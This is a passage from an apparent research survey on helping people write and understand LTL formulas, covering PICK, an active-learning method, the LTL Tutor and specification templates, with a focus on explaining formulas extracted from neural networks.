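Prasad and colleagues use a similar idea to help people write formulas. In their method, PICK, a language model proposes several formulas for an English sentence, and a second program adds variants that contain typical misconceptions. PICK then finds sequences that one candidate accepts and another rejects, and the user classifies them as acceptable or not. These classifications eliminate candidates until at most one is left. If none is left, PICK reports a problem. The participants in the user study knew almost no LTL. For three problems with 9,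 7 and 3 candidates, they needed a median of 13, 10 and 8 classifications.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) follows the same principle for LTL on finite words. The user labels sequences and, where possible, answers questions in plain language. Each label removes every candidate formula that contradicts it, and the method can start from millions of candidates.

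Both methods would suit LEXR's queries well, because a user who wants to ask about "words in which every a has its b" would not have to write the formula, the step where people make the most mistakes. They would help less with LEXR's answers, because PICK relies on a person who knows which sequences are right, and someone who needs an explanation of a network doesn't yet know what it does.

### Training and templates

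Readers can also learn the logic. The LTL Tutor, a free website by the same group, builds its wrong answers from the catalogue of misconceptions, so the program can infer what a learner probably believes from the wrong answer they choose. It then explains the operator, shows a sequence that contradicts the mistaken belief, and selects further questions on the same point. To see whether learners improve, Prasad and colleagues relate the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has already answered, adjusting for each formula's difficulty. This measures progress on the tutor's own questions, but not whether that progress carries over to formulas extracted from a network.

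Templates are easier for readers to understand. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected recurring patterns from industrial and academic specifications, and later researchers did the same for robot missions. If LEXR were limited to a fixed list of patterns, somebody could write one careful English sentence for each and test these sentences on readers once, instead of translating each formula operator by operator.

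The six patterns listed at the beginning (occurrence, absence, order, immediate and eventual response, and until) have only 42 instances over the alphabet {a, b, c}, and 861 pairs joined by "and". A program could check all of these against a sample almost instantly. They include G(a → X b) and F a ∧ F b but not the email pattern, and they would not have captured G(a → X(c U b)), the formula from which Ghosh and Neider's readers learned that a network was badly trained.

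A longer list of templates would cover more rules. The alternating bit protocol mostly needs one more, G(a → (a U b)), for "every run of a's leads directly to a b". But each added template gives the reader another sentence to learn, and a faulty network may follow a rule that nobody thought to include. In that case, the learner should report that no template fits and show the words that ruled out the best candidates, since a reader can at least understand those.
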